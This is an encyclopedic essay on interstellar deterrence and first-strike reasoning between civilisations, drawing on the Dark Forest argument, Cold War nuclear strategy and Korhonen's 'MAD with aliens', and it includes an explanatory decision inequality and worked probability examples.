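# First strikes and deterrence between civilisations spread across space

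## The decision to strike first and the ideas used to analyse it

Interstellar deterrence is the study of whether civilisations around different stars would have reason to attack one another, and what might stop them. Its central problem is the choice a civilisation faces when it finds another light years away. It can strike before the other has done it any harm, try to make contact, or only keep watching. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, calls this the strike question. The civilisation must decide without knowing what the other wants, how fast it is developing, or who else may be watching. Since nobody has yet found another civilisation, the literature draws on physics, formal models and the Cold War, when each of two antagonists could destroy the other.

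Writers take three positions on whether a civilisation should strike first. According to the Dark Forest argument, named after a 2008 novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, a civilisation should stay silent and destroy any other it detects. Some writers disagree, arguing that the prospect of retaliation would stop any attacker who thought it through. Others put less weight on retaliation and more on the resources an attack would need, since a people who live in enough separate places may take too much to destroy. Writers in all three groups compare the danger of leaving the other civilisation alone with the danger of attacking it and the resources required, and most of their vocabulary for that comparison comes from nuclear strategy.

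### Striking first and striking back

Strategists use the term "first strike" for an attack in which one side tries to destroy the other's ability to hit back, before the other has attacked. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the United States Air Force, separates two motives for attacking first. In a preemptive attack, a state believes that its enemy is about to strike and wants to strike before it does. The standard example is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. In a preventive attack, a state expects the balance of strength to shift against it and would rather fight now than later, as when Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility in 1981. The study reduces the decision in both cases to two variables, how certain the threat is and how much better off the state expects to be if it moves first.

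Between stars, almost any first strike would be preventive. Preemption depends on stopping an attack before it starts, and light carries the warning too slowly for that. A weapon that crosses 100 light years at 99 per cent of light speed arrives about a year after the light from its own launch. By the time the target sees the launch, the weapon has covered nearly the whole distance. A counterstrike would reach the launch site about a century later, too late to stop the first attack, though it could serve as revenge or guard against a further one.

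A defender has a second-strike capability if its forces can survive an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. This makes deterrence by punishment possible, in which the defender discourages attack by threatening to retaliate. Deterrence by denial discourages attack by making it unlikely to succeed or not worthwhile, as when a car owner leaves nothing valuable on the back seat, an example from Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*. The pairing of denial and punishment goes back to a 1959 monograph by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. In the formal model in Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019), spending on denial raises the defender's chance of defeating an aggressor's forces, while spending on punishment increases the damage to the aggressor's civilian life.

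Deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment overlap in space. Dispersal, the spreading of people, industry and weapons over many separate places, makes a complete victory harder to achieve and also leaves survivors who could retaliate. A civilisation that disperses for safety therefore gains some power to punish an attacker, even if it does not want that power, and its neighbours may find this hard to ignore.

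### Three ideas from the Cold War

*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), models how two parties who both prefer peace might still fight. In its example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. The burglar would rather leave and the householder would rather let him, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. In the model, each player has a known chance of attacking for no good reason. If peace is worth 1 to each player, a simultaneous attack 0, a successful surprise attack 0.5 and being its victim −0.5, then peace holds as long as both chances stay below one half. If either chance rises above that, both players attack. Small suspicions mostly do not build on each other in this model. They do so only when Schelling replaces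 the players' calculations with a rule that makes each player more likely to shoot the more frightened he is.

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that two nuclear powers do not automatically deter each other, because deterrence depends on the force that remains after the enemy has struck. A journalist had written that even ten thousand Soviet missiles would not make it sane to attack a country with ten bombers and ten hydrogen bombs. Wohlstetter replied that even if the bombers were in strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. To deter an attack, a retaliatory force must meet all six of his requirements: it must be affordable and safe to run in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach the enemy, get through the defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered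 or scattered.

Wohlstetter was also sceptical of dispersal as a main defence. A squadron of heavy bombers with its tankers cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, while a missile that could eliminate it cost perhaps sixteen million. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker had a cost advantage of about ten to one. These figures are for bombers and missiles of the 1950s, on one planet. The case for dispersal in space depends on numerous, distant and possibly moving targets costing more to destroy than to build and operate.

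The third idea is the security dilemma, in which much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Its best-known analysis is by Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy also threatened anyone with a coast or colonies. The severity of the dilemma depends partly on the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome each unit that a defender spends. The situation is defence-dominant when the attacker must spend much more. This cost ratio drives arms races. Jervis separately asks whether it is better to attack with existing forces or to wait, since an advantage in moving first drives sudden wars. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argues that states fare worst when the balance is in the middle of its range, because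 deterrence there requires heavy armament and the wars that do break out are long and destructive. This disputes the usual inference that states simply fare worse as attack gets easier.

Two of Jervis's observations have opposite implications for civilisations in space. The first is that distance and natural barriers generally help the defender. He writes that the lack of any higher authority would matter much less in a world of self-sufficient islands, and civilisations around separate stars look like such islands. The second is that the dilemma eases when others can tell defensive equipment from offensive. That is not possible with a starship, because any ship that can reach neighbours quickly can also bombard them. According to *MAD with aliens* (Korhonen, 2013), a spacecraft at half the speed of light carries the energy of 3.3 gigatons of TNT for every tonne of its mass, about half the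 yield of the world's nuclear stockpile.

Nuclear weapons presented a similar combination, since nobody could defend a city against them. Jervis still treats the result as equivalent to defence dominance, because each side could protect its retaliatory forces cheaply and neither gained by striking first. Whether civilisations light years apart could reach a comparable position depends on how distance affects the information available to them.

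### What distance changes

No message, observation or weapon can travel faster than light. Korhonen calculates that if a million civilisations were spread evenly through the galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker at that distance sees its target as it was 200 years earlier, and a weapon launched at once at close to light speed takes about another 200 years to arrive. The targeting lag, the time between the events the attacker observes and the weapon's arrival, is therefore at least 400 years. At half light speed it is 600. With a hundred thousand civilisations, the spacing grows to about 430 light years and the minimum lag to almost 900 years. In that time the target may have founded settlements that the attacker could not have seen when it chose its targets.

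The attacker also waits a long time to learn whether the strike worked. News of the impact takes 200 years to return. If survivors launch a reprisal at close to light speed on the day they are hit, it arrives shortly after that news, so the attacker may have very little time between learning that the strike failed and being hit itself.

Promises do not help much either. A question and its answer take 400 years at this range, and Korhonen assumes that neither side can do much to verify what the other tells it without a physical visit. Jervis argues that even in ordinary states, leaders who sincerely accept the status quo cannot bind their successors to it. By the time a pledge is confirmed, it is four centuries old and control of the weapons has passed to new leaders many times. Deterrence therefore cannot rely much on declared threats or negotiated limits, and an attacker has to work out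 for itself what the target could do in return.

Interstellar distances reduce one Cold War danger. Nuclear forces stood on alert because their owners might have had only minutes to use them, and that readiness created a risk of accidents and false alarms. Korhonen notes that a retaliator can take its time when weapons need decades or centuries to arrive. A civilisation considering a first strike out of fear also has more time to change its mind, although it may be unable to recall a weapon after launch.

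### An inequality for the decision

One inequality can express most of these considerations. It is an explanatory aid for showing which quantity a given argument is about, not a published model.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | the chance that the other civilisation, left alone, later attacks and inflicts the loss L |
| L | the size of that loss, which a reprisal would also inflict |
| p | the chance that a strike ends the target's ability to retaliate |
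| a | the chance that survivors, if there are any, identify the attacker and hit it |
| w | the chance that third parties, civilisations other than the attacker and its target, hit the attacker because of the strike |
| C | the cost of the strike, including any trade or knowledge that the attacker forgoes |
| G | whatever the attacker gains by the strike apart from safety |

Waiting carries an expected loss of hL. Striking costs C, brings in G, and exposes the attacker to reprisal from two directions. Survivors hit back with probability (1 − p)a, because the strike must first fail to disarm them and they must then find out who launched it. Third parties hit back with probability w. If the two are independent, the attacker escapes both with probability (1 − (1 − p)a)(1 − w), and one minus that figure is the risk of reprisal. Striking beats waiting only if

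hL + G > C + L[1 − (1 − (1 − p)a)(1 − w)].

A capable attacker might have p = 0.9 and face an even chance that any survivors can trace and hit it (a = 0.5), plus a small risk from third parties (w = 0.05). The probability that survivors retaliate is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The attacker avoids reprisal from both survivors and third parties with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the total risk of reprisal is 0.0975. If the strike's cost equals its gain (C = G), striking is worthwhile only when h is above 0.0975, which means the attacker must believe that the other civilisation, if left alone, has at least about a one in ten chance of one day doing it the same harm.

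Better weapons lower that bar to about 0.055 at p = 0.99, but even a perfect strike leaves it at 0.05, the risk from third parties. At p = 0.5 it rises to about 0.29. The bar also depends on C and G, since dividing through by L shows that h must exceed the risk of reprisal plus (C − G)/L. If C exceeds G by a tenth of L, the bar in the original case doubles to about 0.2. For an attacker spread over many stars, L may be a small part of what it has. The same excess of C over G then raises the bar further, so this attacker needs stronger grounds for fear than a civilisation that a single strike could destroy.

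The inequality is a simplification that gives the same weight to a loss next century and a loss in a thousand years. It treats the two kinds of reprisal as independent, although survivors could warn their neighbours, and an attack that left no survivors might also leave fewer witnesses.

The most similar published formula is Korhonen's, which gives the chance that an attacker will be punished for attacking. Korhonen multiplies the probabilities that the attacker has correctly identified the essential targets, that it hits them hard enough, that it permanently destroys the ability to retaliate, and that no third party intervenes, then subtracts the product from one. If each probability is 0.95, the chance of punishment is 0.185, and if each is 0.9, it is 0.34. The bracket above also gives 0.185 if p is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.857, w is 0.05 and a is 1. Korhonen therefore assumes that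 any survivors able to retaliate will find the attacker and do so. The formula also contains no h, so it measures the danger of striking without comparing it with the danger of waiting.

Most disputes in the field concern one or two of these terms. Suspicion affects h, and anyone who argues that mutual fear alone leads to war has to show that h can exceed the threshold without any evidence of hostility. Hiding and dispersal affect both p and C, since an attacker that cannot find every settlement is less likely to disarm its target and must use more resources trying. Attribution, or working out where an attack came from, affects a. If a is close to zero, survivors hardly affect the attacker's calculation, however many there are.

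The attacker has the least evidence for estimating w, which depends on witnesses it may never have observed. Dam adds that unseen civilisations may respond to an offer of contact or to inaction, as well as to a strike, and the inequality leaves this out.

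## The case for striking first

Writers who argue for a first strike believe that nearly every term in the inequality favours the attacker. Another civilisation may be dangerous now and far more dangerous later, and a thorough enough attack leaves nobody to retaliate. The idea developed over several decades, largely in fiction, from attempts to explain why nobody on Earth has heard from another civilisation.

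### Before Liu Cixin

Astronomers call this silence the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who raised the question over lunch in 1950. In *The Great Silence*, Brin (1983) argued that if species can settle other stars at speeds well below that of light, they or their machines should have spread through the whole galaxy by now, yet nobody has found a trace of them. He compared the available explanations without adopting one. One was "deadly probes", machines that copy themselves, travel from star to star and kill whatever civilisations they find. In *The 'Great Silence'*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, the scenario begins with one species in 10,000 being paranoid or xenophobic. Its probes destroy every other species soon after it discovers radio. This would account for the silence even if life were common and star travel easy, and it would give any survivors a reason to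 be careful about leaking radio waves.

Brin was not recommending the probes, and in *Xenology* calls them a "dreadful idea", citing Fred Saberhagen's Berserker stories. The 1983 paper closes on a gentler possibility. In lines that Science Frontiers reprinted, Brin suggests that the silence may be that of a nursery, where adults speak softly so as not to disturb a child. Novelists preferred the darker version, and Greg Bear's *The Forge of God* (1987) compares humanity to an infant crying in the woods and attracting wolves. *Where to Search For Life* (2026) lists authors who used such images before Liu, starting with Murray Leinster in 1945.

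In *The Killing Star* (1995), a novel by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, aliens destroy every inhabited surface in the solar system with missiles travelling at close to the speed of light, for a reason that any species might share. One of the attackers later explains to two captives that humans became too dangerous as neighbours once they could travel that fast. The reasoning goes back to *Pellegrino, Powell and Asimov's Three Laws of Alien Behavior*, which Pellegrino published in 1993 with the novel *Flying to Valhalla*. SFIA's short video *Terrifying Assumptions About Aliens* (2026) lists the laws as three assumptions: survival comes first, wimps do not become top dogs, and advanced civilisations expect others to think the same way. The third assumption has the same effect as the burglar's fear in Schelling's example. Because any fast starship can serve as a weapon, the aliens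 in *The Killing Star* do not wait for a hostile act.

*Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent, 2011), written in 2005 by the physicist Adrian Kent, gives a motive for attacking even a harmless target. Kent suggests that inhabited planets may be so far apart that predators find only those that advertise themselves. Selection on a galactic scale would then leave mostly inconspicuous species, whether or not they hide on purpose. A noisy neighbour endangers a quiet species because the noise may draw predators to the area. The quiet species could move away, but another hidden home is hard to find and the search might expose it. Kent thinks eliminating the neighbour is arguably less dangerous, since some predators may not have noticed the neighbour yet and it will probably become more conspicuous with time. The inequality has no term for this danger, which would make waiting riskier even if h were zero. Kent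 concedes that a predator can hardly attack without becoming conspicuous itself.

Smith (2024) argues in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* that the writers of Brin's generation explained why a civilisation might fear attackers and hide from them, while Liu made it rational for every civilisation to attack.

### Liu's argument step by step

In *The Dark Forest*, the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie outlines a new science of "cosmic sociology" to the sociologist Luo Ji. She asks him to suppose that a vast number of civilisations exist, and gives him two axioms. The first is that survival is a civilisation's primary need. The second is that civilisations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays constant.

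*Dark Forest Theory*, a 2026 online reconstruction of the argument, treats the first axiom as an absolute priority. A civilisation prefers any outcome in which it survives to any in which it doesn't, however much trade or knowledge the latter would bring. The growth axiom makes civilisations rivals, because one cannot have what another has taken. Neither axiom implies that any civilisation is malicious. The pressure to attack comes from two further ideas in the novel.

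One reason to strike first is what Liu calls the chain of suspicion. Suppose civilisation A finds civilisation B. A cannot tell whether B is benevolent, and asking does not help, since a hostile B would send the same friendly reply as a peaceful one. Even if A were sure that B was benevolent, B would still be unsure of A and might attack out of fear. A knows this, B knows that A knows it, and so on without end. Schelling's householder and burglar face the same problem, but it ends when the burglar leaves. Civilisations cannot easily leave their stars, so once two of them have located each other, they stay within reach.

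The other idea, the technological explosion, makes waiting risky even if A is much stronger than B, because a civilisation's technology may leap ahead in less time than a message takes to travel between them and back. If A's capability is a hundred times B's, B can catch up within a 400-year round trip by growing about 1.2 percentage points a year faster than A. Progress may also come in bursts. *Dark Forest Theory* includes a random term in growth, and if that term can be arbitrarily large, no lead is wide enough to rule out B's overtaking A. If the bursts have an upper limit, a large enough lead is safe. B's weakness is therefore a reason for A to strike soon, since B may never again be so easy to destroy.

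A's options now look poor. If it contacts B, it reveals its position to a stranger it cannot trust. If it ignores B, B may find A later, and may by then be stronger. Watching in silence delays the decision, and everything A sees is centuries out of date. A strike from a hidden position removes the danger. Liu compares each civilisation to an armed hunter moving through a dark forest who, on meeting any other life, can only "open fire and eliminate them". The hunter shoots an infant or a tottering old man as readily as another hunter. The infant represents a young civilisation, which could become dangerous through a technological explosion.

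By the same reasoning, a civilisation that has found nobody should keep quiet. *Dark Forest Theory* weighs the risk of broadcasting against its benefits. Broadcasting raises the chance of detection, and detection raises the risk of extinction. Hiding is better when the product of those two increases, multiplied by the value of survival, exceeds the benefits of contact plus the burden of concealment. If broadcasting adds one percentage point to the chance of detection, and detection adds ten percentage points to the risk of extinction, then broadcasting adds one in a thousand to the risk of extinction. It is worthwhile only if contact and freedom from the burden of concealment are together worth at least a thousandth of the value of the civilisation's survival. *Dark Forest Theories* points out that even the oldest and strongest civilisation faces this problem, because it cannot know that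 it is the strongest.

In the last book of Liu's trilogy, an alien called Singer has the job of destroying civilisations that reveal themselves. Singer believes that those with no fear of the forest would "expand and attack without fear". On this view, a broadcast is evidence that its sender is dangerous, and a friendlier message helps the sender less.

The advice to stay silent is easier to defend than the advice to attack, because it requires only that some hostile civilisations exist. In *Dark Forest Theory*, striking is the safer choice only if strikes usually succeed.

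### The four conditions in *Colder Wars*

Liu's axioms leave out weapons, so they don't show whether strikes usually succeed. In *Colder Wars*, the essayist Gwern Branwen considers weapons by asking what made a nuclear first strike tempting in the early Cold War. Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs, or many of them, or hydrogen bombs. Branwen considers this advice foolish in hindsight, since the Soviet Union acquired all of these and the world did not end. But Branwen also identifies four conditions that made striking first tempting, which nuclear war met and conventional war did not, and argues that each holds more strongly in space.

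| Condition | Conventional war | Nuclear first strike | Strike between stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack from everywhere at once | Armies gather on a few fronts | Missiles can reach any part of a country | Space has no passes or valleys, so attackers can come from any direction |
| Devastating effect | Decisive battles are rare | One weapon can destroy a city | Even a small asteroid can exceed an ordinary atomic bomb |
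| No defence | Fortifications can hold, as in the First World War | Only deep burial helps | Breaking up a fast body leaves the same mass flying at the target |
| No useful warning | Mobilisation takes weeks or months in plain view | A submarine's missiles first appear as they leave the water | A dark body is hard to spot, and a very fast one arrives just behind its own light |

The first condition is worst for a civilisation that has everything in one place. Branwen quotes Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Shadow*, in which Bean, a child at a military school, considers how to defend Earth. The farther out the defenders place their forts, the more forts they need, and an enemy can still go round them because space is three-dimensional. Even if the defenders beat ninety-nine squadrons out of a hundred, the last one does terrible damage. "All our eggs are in that one basket", Bean says, and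 he concludes that the only sensible strategy is to send a fleet against the enemy's home world.

Branwen thinks Card underrates the attacker, who need not send warships. The Kuiper Belt, a region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, has an estimated 70,000 objects more than 100 kilometres across. An attacker could enter the belt unnoticed, push one of these objects towards the inner planets, blacken it with soot and fit it with small motors to correct its course. The attacker could also launch a body from another planetary system at a large fraction of the speed of light. At extreme speeds, the target gets almost no warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) describes a ship so fast that a year's journey takes less than an hour on board, and its light arrives only 0.15 seconds before it does. The paper concludes that such sudden threats give a civilisation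 strong reason to hide, or to send out probes and destroy possible enemies in advance.

Branwen concedes several advantages to the defender. A defender can see a spacecraft from very far away and aim a laser at it. The attacker can carry little armour, while people on a planet can shelter under hundreds of metres of rock. A ship in a vacuum struggles to shed the heat from lasers, whereas a planet has oceans to absorb it. Better engineering may also help the defender more, since a planetary weapon involves fewer compromises than one that has to fly. Branwen accepts that a network of telescopes linked to a very large laser would beat any half-plausible fleet.

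Branwen replies that an asteroid has most of the planet's advantages. Its lasers can sit below the surface, use the rock for cooling, and burn away anything the defenders launch at it. The attackers can lose every exchange and still succeed, provided that the asteroid survives until it hits. Branwen admits that it is unclear who would win such a contest, and that the energy needed to accelerate a moon might reveal the attack early enough for the target to prepare, but then assumes that the outcome will not favour the defender. The claim that nothing can stop such a weapon is therefore a pessimistic guess about an engineering contest nobody has analysed closely.

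The four conditions also seem to describe two different weapons. A body that an attacker halts in the Kuiper Belt and lets fall takes about 30 to 70 years to reach the inner solar system, depending on where it starts. It needs relatively little energy and is hard to trace to its sender, but the defenders have decades to notice it. A projectile near the speed of light gives almost no warning, but it requires enormous energy and a launch that others may see. To meet all four conditions, an attacker would need a projectile this fast that is as hard to trace as the falling body.

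Branwen also concedes that a civilisation could keep a fleet in deep space, listening for a regular signal from home and setting off for revenge if the signal stopped. Branwen replies that the fleet may not know whom to attack.

### What the case takes for granted

Both arguments depend on the target living in a few places that the attacker knows about. Bean's Earth meets this condition. The solar system of *The Killing Star* does too, but some people there survive the bombardment by hiding in asteroids and under the ice of moons, and the attackers have to hunt them down with ships.

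One strike must also be enough. An attack that leaves capable survivors turns a possible enemy into a certain one, with a strong reason to build the weapons the attacker feared. If the attacker has to strike again, it loses surprise and gives the survivors and other civilisations more to observe.

The attacker must also stay hidden, from onlookers as well as from the victim. In Liu's plot, Luo Ji stops an alien invasion by threatening to broadcast the invaders' position, and the threat works because civilisations that neither side has ever seen would then destroy the invaders. If there are many such civilisations, striking first is dangerous because it may reveal the attacker to them. Dam examined sixteen treatments of the strike question and found that ten assume a known set of players, which leaves out these unseen civilisations.

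Finally, the case for striking first only works if waiting makes A's position worse, which requires B's power to attack to grow faster than A's ability to survive. Liu's technological explosion gives a reason to expect this, but it could happen to either side. While B grows, A may also be settling new places and moving its forces out of reach. A civilisation that expects to be much harder to destroy in 500 years has a reason to keep quiet until then, even if its neighbour will also be stronger.

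### Objections and replies

One objection to the growth axiom is that matter, though finite, is plentiful. Andrews points out in *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?* that civilisations so far apart would each have near-limitless worlds, asteroids and stars to exploit. Nobody needs to fight over a neighbour's planet while millions of others are empty. The best reply is that growth uses up even a galaxy fairly soon by cosmic standards. In the lecture notes on Brin's paper, a species whose ships travel at less than a tenth of light speed and stop every few light years fills the galaxy in about 60 million years, under one per cent of the galaxy's age. Whoever is ahead when the empty systems run out will be able to dictate terms. Interests may therefore collide eventually, but 60 million years is a long time to look for an alternative. The urgency in Liu's argument comes almost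 entirely from suspicion and the technological explosion, so a defender could give up the growth axiom without losing much.

Kent hopes, as many people expect, that any species able to cross interstellar space will have outgrown conquest, but finds the last few millennia on Earth discouraging. Aliens presumably descend from creatures that competed for scarce resources, and a species that controls a lot of resources has probably kept a strong urge to live and multiply. This argument is enough to show that h is above zero, but not how far above. A civilisation with the same history might equally have learned that cooperation is beneficial, a possibility that Kent leaves open.

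Moiya McTier, an astrophysicist whom Andrews interviewed, doubts that every civilisation would come to the same fearful conclusion, given that cultures on Earth do not. This is a serious problem for the Dark Forest as an explanation of the silence of the sky, since one civilisation broadcasting openly would break that silence. It matters less for the decision to attack, because a civilisation can have good reason to strike even if most others disagree, and Brin's one species in 10,000 would be enough to make the galaxy deadly. The position also doesn't require attackers to enjoy attacking. Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute, who is sceptical of the theory, grants in the same article that aggression has some survival value.

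Earth emits detectable signals, yet nobody has destroyed it. This counts against the idea that attackers are common and quick, though they may be slow or far away.

### How the position sets the terms of the inequality

Advocates of striking first set h high because they cannot verify another civilisation's intentions and its capabilities may grow very rapidly. They set L at everything their own civilisation has. They put p close to 1, arguing that the target is concentrated and cannot defend itself, and a and w close to 0 because the attacker stays hidden. C is small compared with extinction. G is positive if the strike frees matter for the attacker's own growth, but the argument holds even if G is zero.

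With p = 0.99, a = 0.1 and w = 0.01, the total risk of reprisal is about 0.011. If C equals G, the attacker should strike whenever it estimates the chance that the other civilisation would one day destroy it at more than about one in ninety. Concealment matters more here than a perfect weapon. If only p changes, falling to 0.5, the threshold rises only to about 0.06, because the survivors rarely learn who attacked them. If only w changes, rising to 0.2, the threshold rises to about 0.2.

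Making L larger helps the case for striking first less than Liu's survival axiom might suggest, because h must still exceed the risk of reprisal. That is difficult even with these favourable figures. If only one species in 10,000 is a killer, as in the deadly-probes scenario, the chance that a given neighbour is one is about a hundredth of what the attacker needs. To make up the difference, advocates have to add the risk that a peaceful neighbour will turn hostile as it grows or attack out of fear.

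## The case that retaliation deters

Advocates of striking first have to assume that an attack will almost certainly disarm the target and that nobody will trace it. In *MAD with aliens*, the fullest statement of deterrence by punishment between stars, Korhonen argues that no attacker could justifiably be so confident. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either side could destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. Korhonen considers an attacker that bears no malice but has detected an advanced civilisation and is thinking of destroying it because that civilisation may become dangerous later. Much of Korhonen's case rests on what the United States decided when it was in a similar position.

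### The preventive war that America rejected

In the late 1940s several American officers and officials came to see attack as a form of defence. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) traces the idea through war plans and speeches. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of an official report on the bombing of Japan, wrote that an enemy commits an act of war merely by building a force intended to eventually destroy America. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country prepare to strike before an enemy could do it significant damage, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the president should consider this. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace".

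Time's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the case for attacking the Soviet Union soon. America's effective lead in atomic weapons would never be greater. Once the Soviet Union had a couple of hundred bombs, it could destroy the centres of American industry, however many bombs the United States had by then.

In Korhonen's summary of the argument for a preventive strike, if war has some chance of breaking out each year, it will come eventually, and since weapons keep getting worse, a late war will be worse than an early one. Korhonen calls this mathematically sound, but it holds only if the yearly chance does not shrink towards zero. A steady 1 per cent a year gives a 63 per cent chance of war within a century, and the total keeps rising towards certainty. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every ten years, the total never passes about 18 per cent. Anyone who argues for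 a preventive strike, on Earth or between stars, therefore has to show that the danger will last.

The advocates of preventive war lost. After Anderson recommended it in a 1950 interview, the Air Force chief of staff removed him as head of the Air War College. *NSC 68*, a National Security Council policy paper of April 1950, argued that an atomic attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet forces could still overrun most of Eurasia. It added that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, and that many people abroad would doubt the war was just. The paper made an exception for preemption, which means striking first when an enemy attack is already on its way or imminent.

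The idea of preventive war returned in 1954, when a study group of the Joint Chiefs proposed to President Eisenhower that America deliberately bring on a war before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to be a real menace. Eisenhower told reporters that August that preventive war was ridiculous and impossible, according to the newspaper report *U.S. Rejects Proposal For Preventive War*. Planners at the National Security Council (1954) also rejected it in a draft policy that December. They estimated that Soviet leaders were unlikely to start a general war as long as they were uncertain of neutralising American retaliation, so in their view retaliation did not have to be certain to deter.

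Korhonen attributes American restraint mostly to fear of retaliation, since after 1949 some Soviet warheads would have got through and losing even one city would have been a disaster. This fits the planners' reasoning in 1954 better than it fits *NSC 68*, which emphasised that a first strike would not finish the enemy, along with the fate of Western Europe and Americans' moral objections. The worry about failing to finish the enemy also applies in space, but concerns about allies, public opinion and a shared moral code may not. Historians also disagree about how strong the temptation to strike first was. The strategist Bernard Brodie, whom Gentile quotes, thought that only a "very small but earnest minority" took preventive war seriously. Marc Trachtenberg considers the impulse much stronger than many scholars have realised, though two reviewers in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable find him a bit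 too enthusiastic about it. The record is evidence that one power, for several reasons, declined to strike when it had the advantage.

### Korhonen's assumptions

Korhonen makes six assumptions about any conflict between stars, and adds that nothing travels faster than light.

1. Civilisations weigh risks and benefits and do not act at random.
2. A civilisation that need not fear retaliation has little need to destroy others.
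3. Technology has practical limits, so at some point nobody can make their settlements much less vulnerable.
4. No defence works every time.
5. No attack is sure to achieve everything it aims at. A self-contained habitat in the outer reaches of a planetary system might escape, or the target might have sent out colony ships before the weapons arrived.
6. Neither side may be able to verify that the other is peaceful.

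In the sixth assumption, Korhonen grants most of what Liu's chain of suspicion requires, accepting that the two civilisations may never come to trust each other. Korhonen argues that attacking is still a bad gamble.

The argument is that disarming an opponent is harder than retaliating. To be safe from reprisal, an attacker must be almost certain of destroying the target's ability to hit back, while the target needs to keep only enough of that ability to threaten unacceptable damage. Old information is also a bigger problem for the attacker. A retaliator that wants only to cause damage can aim at a planet, whose position it can predict centuries ahead. An attacker that wants to disarm its target has to find every settlement and weapon, including those built after the light it observes left the target.

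According to Boyd's *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence* (2016), nuclear strategists generally accepted that a first strike could succeed only if the attacker faced a manageable number of weapons, knew exactly how many there were and where, and could destroy them before anyone fired or moved them. They thought a "seed of doubt" about any of these conditions was enough to deter an attack. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) similarly concludes from the historical record that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed the country could achieve dominance, or could do so safely.

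Korhonen argues that even an older or cleverer civilisation would have to fight aliens to learn to judge its targets better, and any of those wars might destroy it. Without that experience, it risks making the same mistake as a sixteenth-century raider who sees sails off a modern seaside resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear.

### The formula

Korhonen's formula from the first section, in symbols, is:

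P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no third party)

The first three factors cover the victim's allies as well as the victim. The fourth is the chance that no other civilisation is both able and willing to attack the aggressor before it strikes again.

The risk is about 0.185 if the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each factor, and about 0.34 if it is 90 per cent sure. To bring the risk down to 0.1, the attacker must be 97.4 per cent sure of each factor, and to bring it down to 0.01, it must be 99.75 per cent sure.

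Korhonen leaves readers to judge whether an attacker could achieve even a 90 or 95 per cent chance of success. Boyd discusses a nuclear study in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American strike on China's 20 silo-based long-range missiles and put the chance of destroying all of them at well above 95 per cent. Boyd objects that destroying a country's missiles is not the same as ending its capacity to retaliate. The modelled strike also involved a superpower attacking a few fixed targets on its own planet. An interstellar attacker working from centuries-old observations would struggle to match those odds.

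If an attacker faces an 18.5 per cent risk of retaliation in each war of extermination, it has only about a 13 per cent chance of escaping retaliation in all of ten such wars. Civilisations that have exterminated many neighbours should therefore be rare, unless they become much better at it with practice.

### Why the true figure could be lower

Multiplying the four probabilities treats them as independent, and they probably are not. An attacker with good intelligence is likely to identify the right targets and also to know how hard to hit them. One hidden colony could make both the identification and the destruction fail. When failures cluster, the attacker is more likely to avoid all of them. With four factors at 0.95, the overall risk of failure could be anywhere from 0.05, if they always fail together, to 0.20, if they never do. Korhonen's 0.185 is near the top of that range. At 0.90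 the range is 0.10 to 0.40, and 0.34 is again in the upper part.

The factors also overlap. If P(destroyed) is the overall chance that the strike ends retaliation for good, it already accounts for finding and hitting the targets, so multiplying by those chances counts the same failures twice. With only P(destroyed) and P(no third party), at 0.95 each, the risk is 0.0975. The figure of 0.185 is correct only if each chance is calculated given that the earlier steps have succeeded.

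A retaliatory attack can also fail to do harm. Wohlstetter's requirements for a retaliatory force included getting through the enemy's defences, and Korhonen's formula has no factor for this. The fourth assumption is that no defence is perfect, but one that stopped nine reprisals in ten would reduce the figure of 0.185 to less than 0.02. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a defence against a very fast projectile, and Korhonen thinks it would take advanced technology and a lot of infrastructure in space.

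### How much risk is enough to deter

Korhonen judges whether 0.185 is high by comparing it with the loss that deters nuclear powers. The main source is *Smaller and Safer* (Blair, Esin and colleagues, 2010), a proposal by American and Russian specialists for cutting both countries' arsenals. It argues that deterrence between the two would hold even if only ten cities were certain to be hit in retaliation. Korhonen assumes that retaliation completely destroys the ten largest American cities, which had 24.5 million people, or 7.9 per cent of the population. Rounded up, this gives a credible deterrent of about 0.1 of total loss.

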